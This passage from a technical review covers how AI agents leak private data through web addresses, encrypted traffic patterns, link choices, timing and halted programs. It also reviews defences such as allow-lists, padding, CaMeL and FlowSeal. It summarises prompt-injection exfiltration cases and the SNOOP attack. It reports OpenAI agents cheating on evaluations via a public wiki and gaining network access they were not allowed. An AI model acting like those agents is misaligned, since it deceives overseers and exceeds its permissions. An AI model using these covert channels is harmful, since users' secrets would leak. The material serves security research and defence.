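The results for the two content filters are puzzling. A filter on outgoing requests acts after the model has decided to make one, so it should reduce the number of requests that arrive, not the number of attempts. Yet attempts fell from 30 to 7 with one filter and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is on, but as they describe the filter, the model has no way of knowing about it. The drop may come from how the software counted attempts. Until somebody explains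 it, these rows are poor evidence that content filters work.

A filter on the final answer would have helped little here. In cases like EchoLeak, where the answer contains the address, a filter can help if it recognises every format that the display program will load. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q assistant more simply, by no longer displaying links.

Another option is to ask the user to approve each request, but Lan and colleagues doubt that users can tell a legitimate request from a planted one. OpenAI also worries that frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

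### Tracking where data came from

Lan and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, a form of information-flow control. The system would label web content as untrusted and pass the label on to any tool call that the content influenced. If a labelled call tried to use the network or a secret, the system could block it, ask the user or log it. This would work even when the data looks harmless, because the decision would depend on the label.

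Deciding what influenced a call is difficult because a model processes its whole context together. A cautious system might therefore label every request the agent makes after reading its first page. The software company's agent could then read the documentation for one package and need approval to open the next page.

OpenAI's Safe Url checks the address instead of following data through the model. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, keeps an index of public addresses. If the exact address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain anything private from the current conversation, so the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

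Anthropic built a similar rule into Claude's web tool, which was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. Willison (2026) reported in July that the tool could also follow links in pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used this gap to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

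Even an address with nothing private in it can reveal something when an observer sees the agent choose it over others. As with Lampson's bill, the number of permitted options limits how much each choice can reveal, though the timing and order of requests can reveal more. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, some leakage would remain under OpenAI's rule even with extra restrictions on repeat visits. The post also cautions that the rule protects users only where OpenAI's developers remember to apply it. Still, leaking a few bits per request is much better than allowing an address that can hold a whole key.

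### When others can read an allowed destination

A list of allowed destinations protects data only if nobody else can read what arrives there. In EchoLeak, the allowed Teams service forwarded requests to the attacker. Redirects on trusted sites can also forward data to an attacker if the check covers only the first address. Lan and colleagues add that attackers may take over a legitimate site already on the list.

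The problem recurred in SearchLeak, a later flaw in Copilot. The Next Web reported that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft registered the flaw in June 2026 and has fixed it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* noted no reports of active exploitation and advised administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service, which few companies would think to block.

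Some websites publish what agents send them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German wiki for about two months to share tips for cheating on their evaluations. OpenAI called this misalignment, and it happened without an outsider planting an instruction. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) says the incident exposed gaps in controls meant to limit agents to reading the internet. Such controls work only if requesting a page doesn't change the website, and on some sites it does.

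The software company has this problem with the site that hosts its repository. The agent needs access to the site, but the same domain hosts strangers' projects. A rule that allows the whole domain lets the agent send data to any of those projects. The company would do better to allow only its own repository and let the agent write only where outsiders can't read.

### From a small model to the agents of late 2026

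Lan and colleagues call their setup "attacker-favorable". The secret was in the context, the system prompt did little more than explain the tool, and nothing cleaned the web page first. The model was also far weaker than those in the agents companies use now. The 88.1% therefore doesn't show how often a current agent would leak.

"Silent Egress" argues that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably and use tools better. That is possible, but developers also train models to resist planted instructions, and the study tested only one model. The successful attack on Claude in July 2026 is better evidence that the risk remains in strong, deployed systems, though it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

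A monitor that reads only the agent's answer can't see leaks through link previews, whichever model the agent uses. The percentage of harmless-looking answers could still change with the model, since a stronger agent might notice the planted text and warn the user.

The allowed list should also block a forbidden address for any model, but a stronger agent may respond differently to being blocked. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Nolan, OpenAI's agents found a way to get network access they were not supposed to have. A test with qwen2.5:7b can't show whether such an agent would give up after the first refusal or look for a permitted site that passes the data on.

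## Whisper Leak and later studies: what timing, size and browsing reveal

In Silent Egress and EchoLeak, private text leaked out inside a web address, and whoever ran the receiving server could read it. Someone watching only the network in between usually can't read it, because encryption hides the full address and the page's contents. But they can still see which server a computer contacts, when, and how much data goes each way. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much these details reveal about people who use chatbots and agents.

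### What encryption leaves visible

AI services usually encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard protocol for secure websites. TLS scrambles a message but hardly changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as an equation:

size of the encrypted message = size of the original + C

C is a small constant, so anyone who knows it can work out the original size. Encryption also doesn't hide when a message travels or its destination, which the network needs to deliver it. According to *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), a website's name often travels unencrypted in the lookup that finds its server and in the opening messages of a TLS connection. Newer protocols can hide the name in both places, but many connections don't use them.

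The sizes and timing of a language model's messages are unusually informative because the model produces text one token at a time. Most chat services send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready, so users can start reading immediately. An observer therefore sees a long series of message sizes that roughly match the lengths of the words. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that token lengths can be enough to reconstruct plausible sentences.

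Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model, in which the service predicts several tokens ahead and then checks the predictions. With this method, predictable text arrives faster than surprising text, so the sizes and timing of packets (the units in which a network carries data) vary with the input.

A coding agent is exposed in the same way whenever its model runs on the vendor's servers. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

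### Recognising one topic among many

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could recognise a single topic from the sizes and timing of a model's encrypted responses. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted responses. They trained three types of machine-learning classifier to separate the two groups, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

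Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A stricter classifier usually has higher precision but lower recall. The study's main score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

Twelve models scored above 98% and 17 above 97%. The paper's text says 17 scored above 98%, but its detailed results don't support that. This table shows a selection. The last two columns assume 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic.

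| Model | Best score | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 98.9% | 100% | 10.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o-mini | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout, on Groq's servers | 97.6% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For most models, the sizes carried most of the information. With Mistral Large, a classifier scored 100% from sizes alone but at most 64% from times alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, which hides the lengths of individual words. Its timing was slightly more informative than its sizes.

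### Why rare topics are harder to catch

Nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering. In real traffic the share would be tiny, and even a very small error rate would then produce many false alarms. Let r be the recall and f the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. With 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

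Suppose an observer monitors 1,000,000 ordinary conversations with o1-mini and 100 about money laundering.

| Setting | On-topic conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (20% recall) | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Looser (50% recall) | 50 | about 427 | 10.5% |

At the looser setting, the classifier is wrong about only 0.043% of ordinary conversations, yet about nine in ten of its flags are false.

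The 100% precision is also less certain than it looks. An error rate of 0.043% is one mistake in 2,343 conversations. That number is a fifth of the Quora questions, presumably those the researchers kept for testing. A single misread question therefore seems to make the difference between 100% and 10.5%. Even with no mistakes in 2,343 conversations, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the strict setting would flag about 1,280 ordinary conversations along with its 20 correct ones, and its precision would be 1.5%. Microsoft's own summary of the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

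Using random Quora questions as the background also made the test easier, because few of them come close to financial crime. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from tax evasion. On the other hand, a real observer could train on more data than the researchers did, and scores for GPT-4o kept rising as they added data. An internet provider could also watch the same customer for months and wait for several suspicious conversations.

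### Padding, batching and extra packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, which they singled out because the attack worked well on it and the defences helped it relatively little.

| Defence | What it does | Score without and with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5%, 92.9% | Larger messages |
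| Batching | Sends five tokens together | 98.2%, 94.8% | Text appears in jumps, with a short wait for each group |
| Extra packets | Inserts fake messages at random intervals | 98.1%, 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

Padding leaves the timing unchanged. Batching tokens hides some of both size and timing. In simulations on recorded traffic, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most models. Batching isn't reliable by itself, though, because the classifier still reached 100% precision at 5% recall on Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time.

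In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on GPT-4o-mini running on Microsoft's servers, but for rare topics its precision fell to 2.3% when it was set to catch a tenth of the on-topic conversations. That low precision helps explain why Microsoft considered the practical risk gone after it added padding, although McDonald and Bar Or warn that better methods could revive it.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI mitigated the problem in August by adding a field of random-length text to its streamed responses, and Microsoft later did the same on its Azure cloud service. Mistral made a similar change in September, and xAI also deployed a fix. Some providers declined to act, and several never replied.

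All the measurements predate these fixes, and the models tested are now old. But the leak comes from how services send text, so a more capable model doesn't remove it. The software company could ask its vendor about padding, or turn off streaming for a coding agent that works unattended, since nobody is waiting to read each word. An observer would still see the total size of each response and how long it took.

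### Recognising agents from their traffic

Agents reveal more to an observer because their tools produce distinctive traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and cloud-based agents. A web search produced one burst of data during retrieval and another during the summary. Image generation produced a short description, a pause and then a large burst. Their system, AgentPrint, divides a recording into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and trains a neural network on these counts.

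AgentPrint identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents someone was using, and with 94.1% accuracy which of five types of activity the agent was performing. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are, was 0.866 for identifying agents. The median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that AgentPrint had not seen before.

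Someone who often uses a diagnosis agent probably works in medicine, so the researchers also used AgentPrint to infer users' occupations, sorted into 12 categories. The correct category was among its top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations. For 49 real people, the figure was 69.1%, based on their usage preferences. If the categories were equally common, three random guesses would include the correct one 25% of the time.

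These results probably overstate AgentPrint's performance somewhat, because the researchers wrote prompts that reliably triggered each agent's main functions. Real users also ask specialised agents ordinary questions, which produce much less distinctive traffic. The general finding does extend beyond agents. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) reports that encrypted traffic from modern websites can reveal how a person browses as well as which site they visit.

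### Inferring a question from the sites an agent visits

Some companies run research agents on their own machines to keep their questions private, but the agent still has to contact the websites it reads. Jeong and colleagues found that such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains (site names, without the addresses of individual pages) for a single question. They gave a language model five example questions with the domains visited for each, then asked it to infer the question behind each new list of domains.

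The researchers report recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. That figure is based on GPT-4's ratings of each guess, from 0 to 1 on several aspects, not on the share of questions recovered. For the agent that leaked most, the averages over 20 test questions were 0.77 for the purpose, 0.735 for the type of source and 0.52 for the specific subject. An observer might learn that somebody is comparing visa rules but get the countries wrong. Guesses can also earn part of the score with very little evidence, since they still scored 0.345 for purpose when only 2% of the domains were visible.

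Knowing when the agent visited each site didn't consistently improve the guesses. The names of the sites contained most of the information.

In a second experiment, an agent did a week of research for each of 35 invented people with 32 known traits, such as employment status and religion. For most of them, the researchers inferred 12 to 14 traits with high accuracy, and for some as many as 19. The best results were for health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90). Those two scores may be high partly because the traits are easy to guess, since most Americans are insured and few are veterans.

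Decoy questions offer some protection but require extra searches. When the agent also researched five invented questions for each real one, the score for purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.565. Visiting fewer sites may be a better tradeoff. When the agent visited a tenth as many domains, the score fell to 0.61, and a language model rated the agent's reports about as highly as before. A VPN, which sends all traffic through an intermediary, hides the list of sites from the local network, but the VPN's operator can see it.

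### What an agent's choice of links reveals

AgentPrint and the study of research agents both require an observer on the network. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that the operator of a single website can learn more than the observer in either study. Their attacker runs a site and places a link to it on a page that the agent reads. The attacker can't see the user's question, the agent's reasoning or its traffic to other sites.

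The attacker's site offers references on different subjects, and the agent opens the one most relevant to its task. Each reference has its own address, so the attacker learns which one the agent chose. In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The agent first chooses a reference on biological mechanisms over one on clinical outcomes, then chooses one on the immune response. Neither request contains the user's words, but together they reveal which part of the question the agent is working on.

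As with Lampson's bill, a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. Choosing one of four links can therefore carry 2 bits, and six such choices can carry 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4,096 subjects.

Liang and colleagues compared the agent's choice of link with other things the operator could observe. With four possible subjects, where a random guess would be right 25% of the time, the choice of link identified the correct one in 93.8% of usable trials, the order of requests in 67.9%, and their timing in 58.6%. The accuracy of link choices fell to 50% with 16 distinct subjects and to 13% with 16 overlapping ones, so the researchers' system, SNOOP, offers a few broad subjects first and narrower ones later. At the end, a language model writes the question that best fits the agent's choices.

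The researchers tested SNOOP on four agents, including Codex, each with three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 turns from longer conversations with 26 personas. They listed the main concepts in each question and checked how many SNOOP recovered.

| Measure | StackExchange questions | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
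| Runs in which the agent made usable choices | 94% | 83% |
| F1 for the concepts in a question | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| F1 for facts about the user | not tested | 0.80 |

The concept scores cover only the runs with usable choices. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the researchers also calculated the scores with failed runs counted as zero, and got 0.81 and 0.80.

A language model that writes fluent questions might get some concepts right by guessing. To test for this, the researchers replaced the agent's real choices with random ones and left everything else the same. The F1 score dropped to about 0.1, so nearly all of the recovered information must have come from the real choices.

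It is much less clear how often this would work on the open web. The agents browsed a stored copy of the web, and the researchers put their link on 2,600 pages that agents had tended to visit early in trial runs. The 94% applies to an attacker who already has links on pages that agents are likely to visit.

The attack is also bad at stealing passwords and keys. An agent chooses what to read based on its task, and the characters of an access key normally don't affect which article is relevant. The researchers separately planted instructions to send out an exact secret, as in Silent Egress, and these succeeded in only 0.38% of runs. For the software company, SNOOP is more likely to reveal that the agent is looking into an unpatched security hole than to reveal the repository key.

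### Why content filters and task checks miss it

Liang and colleagues tried four existing defences, and none lowered any F1 score by more than 0.03. The last column shows the F1 score for StackExchange questions with each defence. Without a defence, it was 0.89.

| Defence | What it does | Why the agent's choice gets past it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks web text as untrusted, so the agent won't take it for an instruction | The agent is following a useful link, not a suspicious command | 0.86 |
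| Firewalls | Removes planted instructions from web pages and unnecessary private data from requests | The request contains only an ordinary address | 0.88 |
| Task Shield | Checks whether each action helps with the user's task | Reading a relevant reference does help | 0.88 |
| Fides | Labels data and restricts where confidential data may go | Private context influenced the choice, but the request contains none of it | 0.87 |

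Stricter information-flow control could treat the choice itself as confidential. But like the labels Lan and colleagues proposed, it might require approval for nearly every page.

The researchers did not test limiting the agent to a list of allowed destinations, which could block the attacker's site. This is practical for a coding agent that needs a few registries and documentation sites, but not for a research agent that has to search the whole web.

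Checking the final answer wouldn't help much to detect the attack. In a comparison using Codex, answers produced during the attack covered 87% of the expected concepts, compared with 93% in clean runs, and were typically 1.3 times as long. Someone who saw only one answer would be unlikely to notice these differences.

The researchers' own defence downloads everything a page links to, whatever the question, and lets the agent choose among the local copies. This is Lampson's masking applied to browsing. If the agent needs other pages, the system fetches random ones alongside them. The attacker's F1 score on StackExchange questions fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Precision dropped from 0.87 to 0.29 while recall stayed at 0.91, so the attacker still recovered most of the correct concepts, but mixed with many wrong ones. The agents fetched more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as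 long.

### Leaks without a sender

Liang and colleagues call these choices a "behavioral covert channel", but the usual term is a side channel, because the agent isn't trying to communicate. The other studies also describe side channels. An observer learned something from the traffic of chatbots answering questions and agents doing research. The studies show that the information is available, but not that any model has chosen to signal.

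A monitor therefore shouldn't treat traffic as a sign of misconduct just because it reveals information. Behaviour that depends on a secret unrelated to the task would be better evidence of deliberate signalling. A company could test for this by running the same task many times with different dummy keys in the agent's settings. If the choice of sites or the run times varied with the key, the task couldn't be the reason. The company would then have to find out whether the cause was a bug, a hijacking or the agent's own aims.

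### Limiting what timing can reveal

Some defences work whether or not a leak is intentional. The simplest defence against timing leaks is to make every run take as long as the slowest possible run. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) notes that this has a high performance overhead and restricts how much data a program can process. Random delays add less overhead, but it is hard to calculate how much information still gets through. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang calculated this for a noisy channel with two possible delays in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (1996), but neither Hu's team nor Gray could do so for fuzzy time.

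*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) presents a method that can guarantee any chosen limit on timing leaks, but slows performance. A program called a mitigator holds each result until a time predicted in advance. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers) applies the idea to both side channels and covert channels.

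In a simple version, the mitigator schedules one result for release every q seconds and holds any result that is ready early until its slot. If a slot arrives and no result is ready, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator doubles the interval to 2q, then to 4q after another failure, and so on.

As long as the predictions hold, an observer can work out every release time in advance and learns nothing from the timing. Only failed predictions leak information, so the amount leaked depends on how many different patterns of failures could occur in T seconds of running time.

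1. There can't be many failures. Each one takes up at least a full interval, and the intervals keep doubling, so N failures need at least q + 2q + 4q + … + 2^(N−1)·q = (2^N − 1)·q seconds. Since this can't exceed T, N is at most log₂(T/q + 1).

2. At each interval length, the failure can happen in one of at most T/q slots, or not at all. That makes at most T/q + 1 possibilities.

3. Multiplying the possibilities for all N failures gives at most (T/q + 1)^N patterns. Someone who can tell M patterns apart learns at most log₂ M bits, so

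leakage ≤ N · log₂(T/q + 1) ≤ (log₂(T/q + 1))² bits

Without a mitigator, each slot could contain a result or not, independently of the others, so the slots can carry up to T/q bits. The table compares the two for q = 1 second.

| Running time | Without a mitigator | With a mitigator, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 bits | 140 bits |
| 1 day | 86,400 bits | 269 bits |
| 1 year | 31.5 million bits | 621 bits |

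A year is 8,760 times as long as an hour, but its limit is only about 4.4 times as high, and the long-run rate approaches zero. Short secrets can still be at risk, as with the zero-capacity channels that Moskowitz and Kang constructed, because the first hour's limit of 140 bits is enough for a 64-bit key. A more careful count roughly halves the limit, since longer intervals leave fewer slots, but that still doesn't rule out leaking the key.

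The delay can be severe. Suppose q is one second and the coding agent works for ten minutes before it has a result. By then the mitigator has failed nine times, and its next slot comes 1,023 seconds after the start, so the finished result waits about seven minutes. Later results come out at least eight and a half minutes apart, even if the agent needs only a second for each. A better first prediction would avoid much of this delay. The mitigator could also shorten the interval again after a while, but that would allow more failures and therefore more leakage.

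The software company could probably accept such delays for a finished patch, but hardly for every request to a package registry, since a single task may need dozens. The limit also applies only to timing. To protect a streamed answer, the vendor would have to send fixed-size messages on the schedule, and the sites the agent visits would still be visible on the network.

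## CaMeL: leaks through error messages and halted programs

A computer system can apply its access rules perfectly and still leak information when it refuses a request. Millen pointed out in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) that error messages denying access are a source of information. If a server answers "permission denied" for one file name and "no such file" for another, anyone can find out which private files exist.

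Giving the same answer in both cases solves that problem, but a refusal can also reveal information because it happened at all, or because the program then stopped. This matters for AI agents because some of the strongest defences against prompt injection work by refusing tool calls or halting the agent's program.

### Reading a message one byte at a time

Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) showed how much an attacker can learn from a server that reveals a single bit per reply. Many encryption systems of the time worked on blocks of eight bytes. If a message ended three bytes short of a full block, the sender added three bytes of padding, each with the value 3. The receiver decrypted the message, checked that the padding had this form and removed it.

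An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message can't read it, but can send the server altered copies and see whether it accepts their padding. In the widely used encryption mode that Vaudenay studied, changing a byte in one encrypted block predictably changes the matching byte of the next decrypted block. Each altered copy therefore tests a guess about one byte, and with rare exceptions, the padding is valid only if the guess is right. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs 128 queries per byte on average, or 1,024 for an eight-byte block. A 256-bit key fills four blocks and takes about 4,096 queries.

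One bit per reply is enough because the attacker chooses each question and can combine the answers. Most replies are a predictable "no", so an average reply gives only about a sixteenth of a bit (8 bits over 128 queries). The attack is fast because the attacker can work out each byte separately. Guessing all eight bytes at once would take about 2⁶³ tries.

Removing the error message doesn't necessarily stop the leak. Under IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, a server silently discarded a message with bad padding and logged the error. Vaudenay thought the silence, or the reaction of whoever read the log, could still reveal that the padding was bad. Timing can reveal this too. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Ramzan, 2003), a mailing-list post about timing attacks on the same encryption mode, recommended handling both errors and reply times carefully.

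The TLS protocol limited the damage by ending the session after the first padding error, which left the attacker with a 1 in 256 chance of guessing a byte. Vaudenay proposed checking that a message is authentic before checking its padding. The server then rejects every altered copy regardless of the secret text, so the attacker learns nothing about the text from the rejection.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

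Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. It combines information-flow control with Willison's earlier idea of splitting the agent's work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a request to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him about a meeting at 3pm.

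1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the messages, finds the address and sends Bob a message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never sees the team's messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns the address. Text planted in a message may trick it into returning the wrong address, but can't make it send anything.
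4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels. Because the address came from untrusted messages, the policy may refuse the call or ask the user to confirm it.

Planted text can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. The policies are inconvenient in cases like this example, where the user wanted the agent to take an address from those messages.

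### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on this benchmark. Later tests with newer models show why CaMeL reduces task completion.

Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), three times each, with its policy checks off and on. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested teams of agents with and without CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), setting no policies in either case. They measured task success on one benchmark and attacks on another, with five models on each.

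| Test | Comparison | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Policy checks off, then on | 66.7%, then 37.5% | 1 of 240, then 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Policy checks off, then on | 70.8%, then 37.5% | 4 of 382, then 0 of 357 |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | No CaMeL, then CaMeL without policies | Down 21.6 percentage points | 12.9%, then 0.2% |

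Most of the protection seems to come from fixing the program in advance. Garby and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the banking attacks need a tool call that the program would never contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. The 37.5% is based on only 16 tasks, so its margin of error is about 27 percentage points. Garby and colleagues developed a competing system, but they ran both systems under the same conditions.

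A program fixed in advance may be unable to adapt to what the tools return, which caused most of the failures in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points, less than the average. A coding agent would probably have this problem often, since it has to read the output of a failing test before it knows what to do next.

### What a halted program reveals

CaMeL's labels control what goes into each tool call, but an outside observer can also see whether a call happens. *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared graphics processors, summarises the side channels that CaMeL's developers described: outside requests that depend on private data, errors that change what the program does next, and timing.

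An ordinary program can leak private information by halting on an error. Suppose the software company's agent reads a private bug report, extracts the date of the patch, and then fetches a page from a public documentation site. If nobody has patched the bug, the report contains no date, so the program halts with an error and never requests the page. A site operator who expects the request can infer from its absence that the bug is unpatched.

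The site's operator learns which condition held from whether the request arrived. The web address contains no private data, so a check of the request would find nothing wrong. Removing the text of the error message doesn't help, because the operator never sees it.

An observer who sees only whether the program finished learns at most one bit. An observer who receives several of the program's requests can also see where it stopped. A program with n visible requests has n + 1 possible stopping points, so the halt can reveal up to log₂(n + 1) bits, or 3 bits for seven requests. The same formula applies to a program that makes one request for each item in a private list of up to n items. Tallam and Miller suggest combining such requests into one or capping their number, but did not test either measure.

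CaMeL limits timing leaks by giving its programs no access to a clock, according to *PolicySniff*. This prevents a program from measuring how long its own steps take. However, an outside server can time the gap between two requests, so the release schedules described in the previous section would still be useful.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes the program from the trusted request alone, so an outsider can't simply add a step that fails on a private condition. These leaks are therefore more likely to be accidents in an ordinary program than deliberate signals. The exception is when the quarantined model reads private data and planted text together, because the planted text could then influence whether a later step fails.

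### Strict mode and skipped branches

Ordinary label tracking follows data as a program copies it or calculates with it. In an implicit flow, data leaks by affecting which actions the program takes. In the bug-report example, the report determines whether the program makes the web request, even though the request contains nothing from the report.

CaMeL's strict mode is meant to cover this. It treats everything inside a branch or loop as dependent on the controlling condition, and it also covers errors that affect later steps. The request for the documentation page would inherit the bug report's private label, and a policy could refuse the request whether or not the report contained a date.

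Like the labels that Lan and colleagues proposed, strict mode may require approval for many harmless requests. In their reruns, Garby and colleagues switched all the policy checks on or off together, so the results don't show how much of the lost task success is due to strict mode.

Another system, FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives some idea of how difficult the tradeoff is. It can give each model reply the labels of everything the model has read, which is safe but may be overly cautious. Garby and colleagues note that FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through a program's choices. In tests reported by *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES caught 17 of 40 implicit flows and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no data had passed from source to destination. That paper's own system, NeuroTaint, caught 37 of the 40 and wrongly flagged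 one of the 140, but it also flagged all 14 harmless cases in another group where sources covered overlapping topics.

Strict tracking can also miss a branch that the program skips. For example, a flag might start as "true" with a public label, and the program might change it to "false" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step and the flag keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this type in CaMeL's interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that their version inherits it.

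A standard remedy is to halt any program that is about to change a public value because of a private condition. This closes the implicit flow but creates another halt that depends on private data. Garby and colleagues accept that leak in their own system, LLMbda, and prove a limit on it. If the program fails to finish with probability h₁ for one private value and h₂ for another, then

difference in visible results ≤ (h₁ + h₂) / 2

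The difference here is the statistical distance between the two distributions of results, which is 0 if each result is equally likely in both cases. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 0.03. A program that rarely halts can therefore leak very little this way in a single run.

### Why retries make the leak worse

A leak of one bit per run becomes more serious when the planning model can write a new program after each failure. Garby and colleagues point out that this retry loop is outside the CaMeL interpreter that tracks labels, so each attempt starts without labels even though it may depend on earlier errors. CaMeL reduces the leak by censoring error messages, but the failure itself is still visible to the planning model.

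This resembles Vaudenay's server, which revealed little in each reply but answered thousands of queries. At one bit per run, 64 runs could reveal a 64-bit key. The version of CaMeL that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested avoids this leak because it does not retry after a failure, much as TLS did by closing the session. A company that allows retries should count them across related tasks, because an attacker may be able to trigger the same task repeatedly.

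Garby and colleagues found a way to keep useful error messages. Their agent first runs its program on artificial data in a practice environment, corrects it until it works, and only then runs it on real data. Error messages during practice can be as detailed as the developers like because they reveal nothing about the user's private data.

With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with its protections on, compared with 66.7% for CaMeL without policy checks. The difference is well within the margin of error. The agent could also declare in advance that it would trust certain outside data, and two other models' completion rates were 10 to 12 percentage points lower without that option. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of practice. Practice also can't reveal errors that only the real data would cause, such as the missing date in the bug report.

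CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension to CaMeL, checks a program against security rules before any tool runs. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT gives the planning model a detailed example of how. Nikolaou and colleagues wanted to save time and computing costs, but the early check should also prevent leaks. As with Vaudenay's authenticity check, the refusal can't reveal private data because the system hasn't read any yet. The system still has to check rules that depend on actual values while the program runs.

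### FlowSeal: refusals that protect private records

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) present FlowSeal, which uses information-flow control to protect personal assistants from people who talk them into revealing somebody's private records. CaMeL mainly deals with planted instructions, which FlowSeal leaves to other defences.

FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people allowed to receive it. Summaries and other text derived from a record inherit its restrictions. Ordinary code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient isn't already authorised, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records the assistant has read. It outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might reveal what the records contain.

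One of the attacks in the study exploits refusals. The attacker gives the assistant a shared page that mixes true and invented statements about a person and asks it to clean up the page. The assistant writes nothing private, but it refuses to delete the true statements, so the attacker can tell which ones are true. This attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence was to give the model detailed instructions, compared with 2.3% under FlowSeal.

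Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. But when the owner had been asked and had agreed to a disclosure, FlowSeal passed on only 32.7% of the records, while the other defences passed on 61 to 86%.

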